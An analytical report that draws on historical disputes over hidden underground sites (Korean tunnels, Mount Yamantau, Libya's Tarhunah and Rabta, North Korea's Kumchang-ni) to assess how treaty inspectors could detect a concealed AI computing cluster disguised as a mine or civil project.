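Natural cracks in granite can also cause false alarms. As granite weathers, it cracks along roughly parallel planes, and the cracks fill with clay. Vesecky and colleagues calculated that a filled crack only a few centimetres wide can reflect up to 90 per cent of a seismic wave's power, so it can look like a tunnel on an instrument. In October 1979 a British defence attaché reported, in a telegram published by the Wilson Center (1979), that South Korean crews had dug towards cavities that six boreholes had struck and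 found natural rock formations. The South Koreans remained convinced that a tunnel was there and meant to keep drilling. The attaché suspected that they were trying to save face after a premature leak to the press.

Estimates of the number of tunnels depend almost entirely on defectors. Happer and colleagues cite defector information that North Korea had completed about a dozen by the 1970s. The Korea Times multiplies Kim's reported order of two per division by the 11 divisions along the border and gets 22, if the intelligence is correct, though the divisions may not have dug the number he ordered. The Seattle Times' *Thousands of North Korean tunnels hide arms secrets* (2003) reports that investigators thought there might be as many as 20 besides the four already found.

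Happer and colleagues hoped that a growing number of defectors would lead to new finds, but Choe (2012) reported in *South Korean tunnel hunters* that nobody had found a tunnel since 1990, despite thousands of drilling operations by the army and private enthusiasts. The diggers may have abandoned most of the others early or never started them, or the searchers may have missed them. The drilling results cannot show which explanation is right, because a dry borehole rules out a tunnel only within a few metres.

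The accusers' figures also deserve some scepticism. Atlas Obscura repeats an estimate that 30,000 men an hour could have passed through the third tunnel. Three abreast, with 1.5 metres between rows, they would have had to run at 15 kilometres an hour, carrying their weapons, in a passage 2 metres high. Vesecky and colleagues' figure of about one division an hour is more plausible.

### Mount Yamantau

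Mount Yamantau stands near the town of Beloretsk in the southern Urals. NTI, a nuclear-security organisation, dates the start of underground construction there to 1978. The work caused a dispute in the 1990s, when it appeared to resume. On 16 April 1996 the New York Times, citing Western officials and Russian witnesses, reported that Russia was building a "mammoth underground military complex" inside the mountain. The newspaper described a railway, a highway and thousands of workers, according to the article as quoted in The Living Moon's *Yamantau Mountain Complex Russia*.

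Russian officials variously told the newspaper that the site was a mine, a repository for Russian treasures, a food store or a bunker for the country's leaders in a nuclear war. *Mount Yamantau*, an encyclopaedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes these as answers to repeated American questions. The accounts don't date the answers, so the explanation may have changed over time, or different officials may have given different ones at about the same time. The last three are compatible, since a leadership bunker would need food and might well hold valuables.

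The Defence Ministry did not defend any of them. It replied in 1996 that it did not inform foreign media about facilities "under construction in the interests of strengthening the security of Russia". A ministry would hardly have described an ordinary mine that way, and the reply is a better reason to doubt the mining claim than anything visible on the surface.

American concern continued into 1997. The Jamestown Foundation, a research institute that follows Russia, summarised a Washington Times article on Yamantau, a command post at Kosvinsky Mountain, also in the Urals, and bunker work in the Moscow area. In it, unnamed defence officials asked how Washington could accept Russia's claim that it could not afford to dismantle weapons on time under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear arms, when Russia was paying for such projects. The Pentagon's spokesman answered that Russia was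 still dismantling its weapons "aggressively". The officials based their objection on Russia's spending and cited no evidence of a treaty violation.

Congress went further in a finding connected with the defence authorisation act for 1998, accusing Russia of a "deception and denial policy" over the mountain. According to doc.surf's *Mount Yamantau*, it also complained that Americans had given Russian diplomats tours of Cheyenne Mountain, the American command bunker in Colorado. Russia does not seem to have granted the implied request for a return visit.

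Most outside analysts now treat Yamantau as a command bunker or a shelter. The War Zone's *Putin Reveals Existence Of New Nuclear Command Bunker* lists Yamantau and Kosvinsky as the two known sites that fit the description of a deep nuclear command post. Vladimir Putin had said that an "absolutely secure" facility for controlling nuclear forces was nearly finished, but his published remarks do not make clear which site he meant or whether it was new or refurbished. Almost half a century after the digging began, analysts still infer Yamantau's purpose from its depth, its transport links and the Soviet habit of building such places.

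### Why one claim could be tested

At the Korean border, the United Nations Command controlled the ground above the southern end of each tunnel, so it could drill there without asking permission. The reported explanation was coal mining, and a granite core is enough to rule out coal, even if the tunnel's real purpose is unknown.

Yamantau lies entirely inside Russia. START I limited missiles, bombers and warheads, so American inspectors had no reason under it to enter a command bunker. Many Americans disbelieved the mining claim, but the version reported in the newspapers was too vague to disprove. It named neither the ore nor the part of the mountain being mined, and the Urals are one of Russia's major mining regions.

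Under a treaty, much therefore depends on how specific the host has to be. If it must name the mineral, the grade and the yearly output, rather than just write "mining" on a form, inspectors have claims they can check, some of them from satellite images without entering the site. The right to drill would also help. The halls of the reference cluster might be 20 metres wide, so a line of holes 20 metres apart would strike one, and a strip like the one at the second Korean tunnel would need about 12 holes instead of 69. However, the rigs would stand on the host's territory, and the inspectors would have to know roughly where to drill.

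### A mine around an AI cluster

At 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre, the rock from the reference cluster weighs 1.35 million tonnes. A mine that extracts 10 million tonnes a year moves that much in about seven weeks, so volume alone would not reveal the cluster.

A real mine has other evidence to show, most basically ore. Before opening a mine, a company drills a grid of exploration holes to estimate how much mineral the rock contains and where. The resulting cores and maps normally exist years before the main shaft does. An inspector can ask for them, choose a few holes and have a laboratory analyse the rock again. As in the Korean case, this tests whether the rock contains the mineral supposedly being mined, but with more records to check.

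A mine's workings should follow its deposit. Miners follow a narrow vein through long, thin openings that twist with it, and they extract a flat coal seam in wide, low panels, usually only a few metres high. Thick, uniform deposits such as salt, limestone or Lefdal's olivine leave high, regular halls that could house computers without any change of shape. A hall 10 metres high would therefore be odd in a coal mine but not in a limestone mine. All mines have some openings in barren rock for ramps, crushers and workshops, but half a million cubic metres of halls away from the ore would need a very good explanation.

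Most metal mines then need a mill to crush and grind the ore and separate the valuable part. This leaves *tailings*, a wet, finely ground waste that operators usually store behind dams. A copper mine that processes 10 million tonnes of ore a year, containing 1 per cent copper, would produce about 330,000 tonnes of concentrate at 30 per cent copper and about 9.7 million tonnes of tailings. If the tailings settle to about 1.5 tonnes per cubic metre, each year's waste would fill a pond 20 metres deep and 32 hectares in area. Satellite images show such ponds clearly. A false copper mine would have no tailings, or a pond that did not grow in line with its declared output.

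Coal and some iron ore need less processing, but a mine still has to ship them out. An output of ten million tonnes a year would fill 2,000 trains of 5,000 tonnes, or five or six a day. The railway to Yamantau does little by itself to prove there was a mine, because builders would also need one to construct a bunker. Trains that left full and returned empty for years would have been evidence of a mine.

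When a mine exports its product, buyers, shipping companies and foreign customs offices keep sales records that the host country does not control. Sales records are weaker evidence when a state mine sells to a state smelter, because the same government keeps both sets of books. Some real mines also sell nothing for a long time, because owners may dig for years before they reach ore, and prices can collapse before they do. Missing tailings are therefore weak evidence of a cover story in the early years, provided that exploration drilling came first and the tunnels lead towards the deposit.

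These checks would catch a false mine but not a dual-use one, where a cluster occupies extra halls in a working mine and the ore, tailings and customers are all genuine. The best external clue to a dual-use mine is probably its electricity supply. Suppose the mine and its mill use 50 kilowatt-hours per tonne of ore, a round figure for illustration. At 10 million tonnes a year, they would draw 57 MW on average. The reference cluster would add 150 MW, or about 130 kilowatt-hours per tonne, bringing the site's total to more than three times what its output could justify.

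A mill also draws a steady load, so the inspector has to compare electricity use with tonnage, which can be checked roughly against the tailings. Even this comparison works only if the cluster is inefficient or the mine is small. At the efficiency that Epoch AI projects for 2028, the same computing power would draw 44 MW and add 39 kilowatt-hours per tonne. Harder ore or a deeper shaft could account for much of that, so the inspector would need to see the mine's meter readings for each level.

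## Tarhunah: an alleged chemical weapons plant explained as part of a water project

Libya linked a group of tunnels near Tarhunah, about 60 kilometres south-east of Tripoli, to the Great Man-Made River, a huge and genuine scheme to pipe water from aquifers under the southern desert to the cities on the coast. The United States said that Libya was building a chemical weapons plant in the tunnels. Unlike the Russian mining claim, which outsiders had almost no way to check, Libya's explanation referred to a project that anyone could look up.

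The accusation became public in February 1993, when American intelligence officials told the New York Times that Libya had disguised an underground plant in a hillside as part of a water project, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Libya Reportedly Building Another Chemical Weapons Plant*. They thought work had begun late in 1992 and the plant would start operating late in 1993.

That forecast soon slipped. In January 1995 the CIA's director, James Woolsey, told the Senate that Libya would probably finish the plant by the end of the decade, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Libya Has Trouble Building the Most Deadly Weapons* (1995). In February 1996 his successor, John Deutch, accused Libya of building the world's largest underground chemical weapons plant. Jeffrey Lewis's *Tarhuna CW Facility* (Arms Control Wonk, 2007) quotes a fuller account that a State Department spokesperson gave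 a few months later. The spokesperson said that work had begun in about 1992 and that Libya described the place as a training site for workers on the river project. The department expected the plant to be a new version of Libya's earlier one at Rabta and to make mustard gas and perhaps nerve agents.

The tunnels were probably much smaller than that description suggests. Sinai's *Libya's Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1997), which summarises press and intelligence claims, describes three tunnels, each 450 feet (137 metres) long, under 100 feet of sandstone and several feet of reinforced concrete. The Wisconsin Project counts only two. Three tunnels of that length, if each were 20 metres wide and 10 metres high, would have a total volume of about 82,000 cubic metres, a sixth of the reference cluster's. Sinai also repeats a description of a labyrinth covering six square miles, which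 is hard to reconcile with a few short tunnels unless that area includes the surrounding land.

### Rabta as the reason for suspicion

American officials had already had a similar dispute with Libya over a plant at Rabta, about 65 kilometres south-west of Tripoli. Libya began building it in the mid-1980s and insisted that it would make medicines. According to Terrill's *Libya and the Quest for Chemical Weapons* (1994), American intelligence had identified the plant by 1985. Libya could not build such a factory itself, so it had to import almost all the components and rely on foreign experts, which made secrecy very difficult.

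Terrill lists other signs that did not fit a medicine factory. Libya gave Rabta far stronger air defences than it normally gave economic sites. A bomb-casing factory stood next door. American agencies apparently also intercepted telephone calls between Libyans and West Germans involved in the project.

The suppliers also had a cover story. According to the Wisconsin Project, the main contractor, the West German company Imhausen-Chemie, set up a trading firm in Hong Kong with a branch in Hamburg. Imhausen sold equipment to the branch, supposedly for a pharmaceutical plant in Hong Kong called "Pharma 150", and the branch shipped it to Libya. The West German government at first denied that German firms were involved. After press reports forced it to reverse its position, Germany made it illegal for its nationals to sell even low-tech goods to any programme for weapons of mass destruction.

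Rabta's cover story was partly true. Two-thirds of the main building made medicines, and the mustard line occupied the remaining third, behind an internal wall. The commercial side also made one of the chemicals that the mustard line needed. A visitor who saw only the commercial side would have found a working drug factory.

In March 1990, after the United States hinted at an air strike, Libya reported that a fire had wrecked the plant. Commercial satellite images soon cast doubt on the story. Terrill recounts that the president of Spot Image, the French company that sold the images, said the blackened areas were "mostly paint".

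This history reasonably made American officials more inclined to disbelieve Libya about Tarhunah. It also gave Libya a motive to dig, because the Gulf War had shown that aircraft could destroy chemical plants on the surface. But a state's bad record at one site is weak evidence of what it is doing at another. The strongest specific evidence about Tarhunah concerned purchases.

### What Libya reportedly bought

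According to the Los Angeles Times, a German government official gave the first official hint of a second plant in February 1993. He cited intelligence reports that West European firms had supplied materials for it, and said that two German companies had since halted their deliveries. Sinai lists more purchases, many of them made through the Libyan state company Jowfe. The last column of the table below is this report's own judgement.

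| Reported purchase or order | Reported source | Would a water project need it? |
|---|---|---|
| 60-ton boring machines | Westfalia-Becorit, Germany, through a Thai middleman | Yes, if it had tunnels to dig |
| Specifications for 150-metre tunnels | Sauer, Austria | Possibly |
| Air-purification system with fire-resistant protection | Switzerland | Hardly, on that scale |
| Two chemical production plants | APV, Britain, through its Malaysian subsidiary | Only for treating water |
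| Reactors and pipes lined with Teflon | Not named | No |
| Pinacolyl alcohol, an ingredient of the nerve agent soman | Part of the APV order | No |
| Ethylene oxide and dimethylamine | Hassco, Belgium | No, though other industries use both |

The boring machines showed that Libya was tunnelling, which it did not dispute. The pinacolyl alcohol is much stronger evidence of a weapons plant, because it has few industrial-scale uses apart from making soman. The corrosion-resistant reactors fall between the two. Ordinary chemical plants use them too, so they are strong evidence only if the buyer claims to be moving water.

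The list is also weaker than its length suggests, because nearly everything in it except the boring machines comes from one April 1994 article in the Italian magazine Panorama. If that article was wrong about Jowfe, most of the list would be unsupported. Part of the article does seem to have been right, because the chemicals that Libya gave up ten years later included pinacolyl alcohol.

Photographs contributed less. Sinai notes that the entrance lay in a long, narrow valley between two peaks, where satellites had difficulty seeing it. The Pentagon published an illustration of the site in 1996, and Lewis later used it to find the place on Google Earth. He also noticed other construction nearby that might attract an analyst's attention. Such images can show that a portal exists, but a presidential commission that reviewed American intelligence on Libya found, in its *Case Study*, that chemical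 plants have few features analysts can recognise from above.

### Libya's answers

Besides calling the site a training centre, Libyan officials at various times described it as a petrochemical complex and as part of the river project itself, Sinai reports. They also described the suspected chemical sites in general as drug factories or parts of a water reservoir system. A training centre could belong to the river project, but a petrochemical complex is a different explanation.

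Qaddafi arrived in Egypt on 24 May 1996 for talks with President Hosni Mubarak and was still there five days later, according to MEED (1996), a Middle East business magazine. He told Mubarak that the American photographs were fakes and repeated that the site was part of an irrigation project. He had also refused to let American inspectors visit.

Libya's refusal to open the site looks suspicious, but an innocent government might also have refused. Libya had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, so it had no duty to admit anyone. It also had reason to fear that a visit would help the Americans plan an attack. When reporters asked the US defence secretary, William Perry, whether the United States would let the plant open, he answered "No", and he would not rule out force. North Korea later opened a disputed site at Kumchang-ni to American visitors. Libya offered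 no comparable access, and its claim that the site was part of a water project remained untested.

### The halt, and what Libya disclosed

Work seems to have stopped in late 1996. The defence analyst Anthony Cordesman said at the time that it had ceased, and a Western diplomat in Cairo reported little security around the site. Israeli military intelligence claimed in February 1997 that workers had resumed construction and were installing production equipment. Sinai judged that this justified continuing American worries. In December 1997, however, the State Department said that construction had ceased. NTI's *Libya Chemical Facilities* describes few signs of activity since the late 1990s.

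Throughout 1996, the United States publicised the site, threatened to attack it and pressed other governments to cut off its suppliers. Any of these could have persuaded Qaddafi to stop. The cut-off was only partly effective. Sinai reports that Libya replaced the German spare parts for its boring machines with parts from China, India and South-East Asia.

In December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its chemical and nuclear weapons programmes, and soon afterwards it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the treaty, sent inspectors. OPCW (2004) reported that they had verified Libya's chemical weapons declaration, which listed about 23 tonnes of mustard gas, over 1,300 tonnes of precursor chemicals, two storage sites and one inactive production plant, at Rabta.

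The declaration did not include Tarhunah or Sebha, a desert base where Libya had allegedly built another underground plant. Lewis takes this from an editorial in the CBW Conventions Bulletin, because the declaration is confidential. He suggests that Tarhunah may have been a false alarm.

Libya had a second set of production equipment. Donald Mahley, the American official in charge of the disarmament work on the ground, said that Libya had imported it for another plant but never installed it, and that it was still in its shipping crates. American officials understood that plant to be Tarhunah. Lewis suggests that the crates may instead have held one of the two production lines that Libya apparently declared at Rabta. Mahley strongly defended the earlier intelligence on Rabta but, Lewis notes, did not address the doubts about Tarhunah.

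The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a production facility may explain part of the gap. It covers equipment designed or used for making the weapons, and any building that houses that equipment. Empty tunnels might therefore fall outside the definition even if Libya had dug them for a weapons plant, but Libya would have had to list the crated equipment somewhere in the declaration.

The 2004 declaration was also incomplete. After the 2011 uprising that overthrew Qaddafi, the new authorities reported two more sites with chemical weapons material that he had hidden, according to NTI's *Libya Chemical Overview*. Tarhunah's absence from the declaration is therefore evidence against the accusation, but does not disprove it.

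Neither the accusation nor the water-project explanation has been publicly confirmed. The OPCW did not report a weapons plant at Tarhunah, and the tunnels apparently never held production equipment. Libya did have a chemical weapons programme, a supply of nerve-agent ingredients and an uninstalled production line, so it probably intended to make chemical weapons in the tunnels. But the claim that it was building the world's largest underground chemical weapons plant was as much a prediction about the site as a description of it.

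### Checking the story against the pipeline

The river project was a good cover. It brought foreign workers, heavy machinery and construction traffic to many parts of Libya, and in the early 1990s its builders were extending the network towards Tripoli, so digging in the hills behind the capital would have surprised few people.

The water project also gave outsiders something to compare the site with. The project's main pipes are about 4 metres wide, and crews mostly laid them in trenches. A tunnel that carries water needs an opening at each end and must line up with the rest of the network. An inspector could have compared Tarhunah with the pipeline's route and its planned water levels. If the tunnels ran 137 metres into a hill and stopped, they could not have carried water through it.

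The tunnels could have been a reservoir, as Libya's general explanation implied, but they would have been a small one. A pipe 4 metres wide carries about 12.6 cubic metres a second if the water moves at 1 metre a second, which would fill all three tunnels in under two hours, even at the generous dimensions assumed above. Engineers build small tanks to steady the pressure in a pipeline, but they would have little reason to put one under 30 metres of sandstone and a thick layer of concrete.

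Libya's claim that the site was a training centre was the hardest to check on a map, because a training centre need not lie on the pipeline route or connect to anything. An inspector would have had to ask for lists of trainees, course records and the names of instructors. Engineers from Dong Ah, the project's South Korean main contractor, could have said whether they knew of the centre and why workers who laid pipes in trenches needed to practise tunnelling.

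The project's total volume would have been a poor test. A trench 7 metres deep and 7 metres wide yields about 50 cubic metres of soil for each metre of pipe, so 10 kilometres of trench would match the whole reference cluster, and the pipeline runs for well over a thousand kilometres. But crews put much of the soil from a trench back around the pipe and the rest lies along the route, so the reference cluster's spoil, heaped beside one portal, would need a separate explanation.

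These checks also apply to other megaprojects with published plans. Caverns are much easier to explain as part of an underground hydropower station than as part of a pipeline. Inspectors should therefore ask what the project needs at that exact place and compare the answer with plans that predate the dispute. Contractors and lenders often hold copies, which the host country would find hard to alter.

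### Supplier evidence for a hidden cluster

At Tarhunah, purchases gave analysts their best clue to what would go into the tunnels. For an AI cluster, the equivalent would be chip purchases. Few companies can make the class of chip that the reference cluster needs, and an unexplained order for 100,000 of them would be hard to attribute to a mine or a water project. Chips are less incriminating than pinacolyl alcohol, though, because thousands of legitimate buyers want them, so suspicion would come from the chips going missing.

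Rabta and Tarhunah show how buyers can hide where goods end up. The buyers used a false destination in Hong Kong, a subsidiary in Malaysia and a middleman in Thailand, and many of the German sales to Rabta were legal at the time. A chip register that recorded only the first sale would not reveal such diversions. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are now and check some of them in person.

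Any large underground project might use transformers, just as it might use boring machines. A 150 MW supply needs only a handful of large transformers, but each is heavy, slow to obtain and likely to be noticed in transit. Delivering one to a training centre for pipeline workers would be hard to explain.

Cooling equipment is just as ambiguous. The reference cluster would need about 20 heat exchangers of the size used at Lefdal, but factories, power stations and district heating networks buy similar equipment. An order would stand out only if its total capacity far exceeded what the declared project could use.

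Supplier evidence also rarely shows where goods end up. Libya's production equipment stayed in crates in a warehouse, so an analyst who knew every item on the invoice could still have been wrong about the tunnels. The presidential commission criticised American analysts for treating purchases as proof that Libya could make working weapons. They had estimated that Libya had made up to 100 tonnes of mustard gas, but Libya declared about 24. The error would probably be smaller for chips, which work as soon as technicians install them in a suitable building, but purchase records would still not show which building that was.

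The Sebha case shows the risk of relying on suppliers' names. Sinai lists German, Swiss and Italian firms that reportedly helped to design or equip the alleged plant there, and repeats reports that the plant made nerve gas. Libya's declaration included no such plant. Terrill records that in 1990 the White House spokesman said of suspected second sites that nothing had "panned out so far".

The hardest part of the method to use elsewhere is its reliance on foreign suppliers. Libya bought nearly everything abroad, so other governments could question the sellers, prosecute them or stop the deliveries. A state that makes its own transformers, pumps and tunnelling machines would leave few foreign records of them. For most countries, the main exception would be chips, which they would still have to buy abroad. If a state could also make advanced chips, inspectors would learn little from foreign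 sales records and would need access to its factories.

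## Kumchang-ni: a suspected nuclear site opened to inspection

Unlike Libya, North Korea let American inspectors into a disputed excavation, near the north-western village of Kumchang-ni, after nine months of accusation and bargaining. The inspectors walked through the tunnels in May 1999 and May 2000 and found them empty both times.

The site mattered because of the Agreed Framework, an October 1994 deal under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon, its main nuclear centre. In return, an American-led consortium was to build two modern power reactors and supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the reactors were ready. A new graphite reactor or related plant anywhere else in the country would have broken the deal.

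### Why analysts suspected a reactor

On 17 August 1998 the New York Times reported that American spy satellites had photographed thousands of workers digging into a mountainside. According to the summary in the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 17 August, 1998* (1998), intelligence agencies believed that North Korea planned to build a reactor there and a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. They expected the work to take another two to six years. The Los Angeles Times ran the headline *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say*.

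NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, which spells the name differently, dates the first satellite pictures of tunnels and pipelines to 1989 and gives three reasons for suspicion. The spoil suggested an excavation large enough to hide a reactor, a reprocessing plant or both. Dams and a pipeline could have formed a cooling system. The military construction crew that had built Yongbyon was also working on the site.

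South Korean reports went further. The Federation of American Scientists' site profile *Kumchangni* cites their descriptions of a 3,000-volt wire around an artificial lake, a large guard force, and an excavation of 400,000 cubic metres, enough for a graphite reactor in the 200-megawatt class. In October 1998 Kim Deog-ryong, an opposition lawmaker in Seoul, said that the dam, the wiring and the elite engineers proved the site was nuclear. The reported 400,000 cubic metres is at the lower end of the range for the reference cluster, so Kumchang-ni may have been about the right size for such a cluster.

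The dams and pipeline were the best evidence of a nuclear site, because a bunker or a storehouse needs little water. A hydropower station would need them too, although North Korea does not seem to have claimed that it was building one. The spoil shows only how much rock was removed. The builders' identity is a weak clue because army engineers do most of the digging in North Korea. For example, CSIS, an American research institute, describes specialised engineering troops starting a missile base in the early 1990s at Kumchon-ni, a different place with a similar name.

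American officials disagreed. Experts at the Defense Intelligence Agency had tentatively concluded early on that the tunnels might serve an industrial or military purpose unrelated to the nuclear programme, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 August 1998* (1998). The Federation of American Scientists reports that non-proliferation officials in three key agencies had not heard of any such nuclear project, and adds that building a reactor underground is very difficult for any country. The White House said that North Korea was still complying with the 1994 deal. Nobody had seen workers pour cement for a reactor or a reprocessing plant, and excavation alone did not violate the deal.

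### The explanation and the price

North Korea denied that the site was nuclear. According to NTI, North Korean officials said in talks in December 1998 that it was for storing food. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* reports a different explanation, that the site served national security. A military food store would fit both descriptions, but it would be unlikely to need dams.

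In September 1998 North Korea offered to allow a visit with conditions, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The conditions became clearer in November, when the American envoy Charles Kartman spent two days in Pyongyang and left without access. The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site* reports that North Korea asked for money and the Americans flatly refused. The reported price was $300 million. By the last round of talks, in New York, North Korea was reportedly asking for a million tons of food.

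The two governments reached an agreement on 16 March 1999. In the *U.S.-DPRK Joint Press Statement* (1999), North Korea promised "satisfactory access" through a visit in May and further visits to remove American concerns about the site's future use. The United States promised "a step to improve political and economic relations". The step turned out to be a project, run by American charities, to help North Korean farmers grow more potatoes. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-North Korea Agreement on Suspect Site* (1999) reprints a statement by Secretary of State Madeleine Albright that the American team would see the entire site on each visit and that Washington had rejected demands for "compensation".

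The United States announced 100,000 tons of food aid for North Korea six days after the agreement and another 400,000 tons on 17 May, the day before the inspectors' trip began. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* puts the year's total at 600,000 tons. The administration insisted that it gave food on humanitarian grounds alone. Benjamin Gilman, the Republican chairman of the House committee on foreign relations, told the Los Angeles Times that the agreement "smacks of a 'food-for-access' deal" (*N. Korea to Open Suspected Arms Site to the U.S*, 1999). Some press reports mentioned a confidential document that promised 500,000 tons.

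NTI, citing a South Korean magazine, values the 600,000 tons at about 300 million dollars, which would mean that North Korea got its original price in grain. That valuation is probably too high. It works out at 500 dollars a ton, and the North Korea Advisory Group's *Report to The Speaker* (1999), written by Gilman and other congressional critics of the policy, put all American aid to North Korea, including fuel oil, at a little over 270 million dollars a year. The United States had also pledged 500,000 tons in 1998, so the increase was only 100,000 tons. But that pledge also came during the dispute, and the timing in May 1999 makes it hard to believe that the food and the visit were unrelated.

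Washington had to bargain for access because the Agreed Framework gave it no right to enter an undeclared tunnel. Gilman worried that other governments would learn to demand something in return for proving their compliance. The Defense Department reportedly wanted to see 12 more sites, according to CBS News' *N. Korea* (1999), an Associated Press report. A treaty with challenge inspections would settle the terms of access in advance, as the IAEA's standing rights were meant to do in Iran, though a host country can still delay inspectors.

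### What the inspectors found

The American team of fourteen, which included technical experts, travelled on 18 May, entered the site on 20 May and finished on the evening of 22 May. After an orientation tour led by the local official in charge, the Americans spent two days underground, crossing the tunnels several times at their own pace and on a route they chose in consultation with their hosts. They saw no sign that North Korea was hiding any part of the complex. The State Department published its report on 25 June, and Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reprints it.

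The inspectors could measure and film every underground area at the main complex. Above ground, they could photograph facilities that the two sides had agreed on, and they visited dams under construction, an electrical substation, utility buildings and construction workshops. The report does not mention taking samples. Haksoon Paik, a researcher at the Sejong Institute in South Korea, implied in *The Kumchangni Inspection and Perry's Visit to North Korea* (1999) that the team had collected some. State Department spokesman James Rubin declined to answer when a reporter asked whether the team was holding any material from the site.

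The team found a large complex of tunnels. Workers had almost finished digging it to its current layout, but nearly all the tunnels were still bare rock, and there was no indication that anyone had ever installed equipment. After the measurements had gone to technical experts, the State Department reached these conclusions, as the Federation of American Scientists summarises them:

- The site contained no plutonium reactor or reprocessing plant, finished or under construction.
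- Its size and layout made it unsuitable for a plutonium reactor, especially a graphite-moderated one of the Yongbyon type.
- It was also not well designed for a reprocessing plant.
- Because it was a large underground space, it could hold such a plant in future after substantial changes.

The United States therefore concluded that the site did not "at present" violate the Agreed Framework. Two days earlier, Rubin had said in a *Daily Press Briefing* (1999) that suspicions remained. The published report gives no dimensions, so outsiders could not check the reasoning about the layout or compare the space underground with the heaps of rock outside. Excavating 400,000 cubic metres, the South Korean figure, would have left about 600,000 cubic metres of broken rock. If the inspectors had measured much less space than the heaps implied, they would have had reason to look for halls they had not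 been shown.

A second team visited from 23 to 27 May 2000. According to the U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000), the North Koreans again gave unhampered access, and nothing had changed in a year.

### False alarm, or a site changed before the visit

Kenneth Quinones, who had been the State Department's desk officer for North Korea and had made thirteen trips to the country, had argued from the start that the suspicion was premature. In *North Korea's Underground Construction* (1998) he explained that military leaders remembered the American bombing of the Korean War and had put many factories and most military installations underground. While living at Yongbyon, he heard explosions inside a nearby mountain, watched the heaps of rock grow, and concluded that soldiers were blasting shelters for anti-aircraft guns. At the resort of Myohyang-san,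 thousands of workers had been tunnelling into the mountain since 1994 to build a hall to exhibit gifts to Kim Jong Il, leaving huge piles of crushed granite.

Analysts looking at satellite images could easily have mistaken the exhibition hall for a weapons site. The North Korea Advisory Group cites an estimate of 8,000 underground structures across the country. With so many, a few will have large heaps of excavated rock, guards and a nearby reservoir for ordinary reasons.

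Part of Quinones's evidence concerned the wrong area. Kumchang-ni is north-west of Yongbyon, but the first press reports put the site 25 miles to the north-east, and he described mines, roads and a helicopter flight there. The mistake does not affect his general point about North Korean building habits, but he had no direct evidence about the site. He also proposed a test. If Pyongyang had nothing to hide, it should admit visitors, and if it refused, "then it is time to become concerned". North Korea at first refused and later agreed, so the test gave no clear answer.

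Critics suspected that North Korea had emptied the site. Henry Sokolski, an American non-proliferation specialist, pointed out that the country had had almost a year to "clean out" the tunnels. The Arms Control Association reports that sceptics also cited satellite images showing more vehicles and people at the site before the inspection. The Christian Science Monitor's *North Korea's Nuclear Project Is Seen as Threat* describes how North Korea had already buried a suspected nuclear waste dump earlier in the 1990s and planted grass and trees on top.

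Restoring bare rock would have been much harder. A reactor or reprocessing plant needs foundations, shielding, pipes and anchor bolts, and removing them would leave drill holes and broken concrete. American satellites had also been watching the site since before the dispute became public. In the U.S. State Department's *Daily Press Briefing* (1999) of 28 May, Rubin argued that the site had not yet reached the stage where anyone would expect to find equipment other than for construction. The extra vehicles may have been removing construction gear or preparing for the visitors.

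North Korea may instead have planned something nuclear and abandoned it after the site became public. The visits could not rule this out. The lack of progress between May 1999 and May 2000 could mean that the project was cancelled, but it could also mean that North Korea, a poor country, had run out of money or had no urgent use for the tunnels. The layout is some evidence against a planned reactor, because the digging was almost complete and there was no hall suitable for one.

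The layout is much weaker evidence about uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb, because enrichment uses rows of slender centrifuges that fit into ordinary halls. The conclusions published in June 1999 covered a reactor and a reprocessing plant. Sokolski noted at the time that North Korea was reportedly working on centrifuges.

Later claims about Kumchang-ni are weak. NTI repeats a defector's story that the site vented fumes from an underground uranium mill about 30 kilometres away. That is implausibly far for an exhaust duct, and the story became public through a Korean translation of a Chinese interrogation report. 38 North's *North Korean Underground Facility* (2017) used older images to conclude that a small installation nearby, which a Voice of America report had called a possible missile silo, probably was not one. *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites* (Albright and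 Faragasso, 2026) lists an outdoor site for testing nuclear-weapon explosives that Western sources also call Kumchang-ni. Nothing connects it to the tunnels, but an inspection limited to one complex would not cover a test ground elsewhere in the district.

North Korea almost certainly had no reactor or reprocessing plant at Kumchang-ni and was not close to having one, but the purpose of the tunnels remains unknown. The visit was a poor test of North Korea's honesty. Both administration officials and their critics had expected the inspectors to find nothing, because they thought Pyongyang was extremely unlikely to admit anyone to a site with something in it. Paik suggested that Washington, Seoul and Pyongyang could all accept a report that the site was free of nuclear activity but that its past could not be determined. He thought Seoul mainly needed a result that would satisfy Congress, because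 South Korea's policy of engagement depended on American support.

### Why the same inspection would say less about an AI cluster

The Americans cleared Kumchang-ni largely by asking whether the forbidden equipment could fit into the space. This test works for a graphite reactor because the reactor's size determines how large the hall must be. The Yongbyon reactor follows the design of Calder Hall in Britain, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Pursuing the Bomb in North Korea*. Calder Hall's steel reactor vessels were about 20 metres tall, and engineers needed more height above them to load fuel. A vessel that size would not fit in a tunnel 6 metres high without a great deal more digging.

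An AI cluster has no such requirement. Server racks are usually a little over 2 metres tall, and each floor of a Lefdal data hall is only 4 metres high. If the 400,000 cubic metres reported for Kumchang-ni were all tunnels 6 metres wide and 6 metres high, they would run for 11 kilometres and have about 67,000 square metres of floor. If two-thirds of that went to access, cooling plant and transformers, some 22,000 square metres would remain, slightly more than the reference cluster needs. The long layout would be less convenient than a group of caverns, but it would work.

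| What an inspector could check | Graphite reactor | Reprocessing plant | AI cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space in the rock | One very tall hall | Long row of shielded rooms | Almost any tunnel that a truck can enter |
| Fixed works before equipment arrives | Foundations for a core of hundreds of tonnes, thick shielding | Thick concrete walls, remote-handling gear | Level floors, pipes, cable trays |
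| Heat to remove | Tens to hundreds of megawatts | Little | About 150 MW |
| Traces after removal | Radioactivity | Plutonium on surfaces | Almost none |

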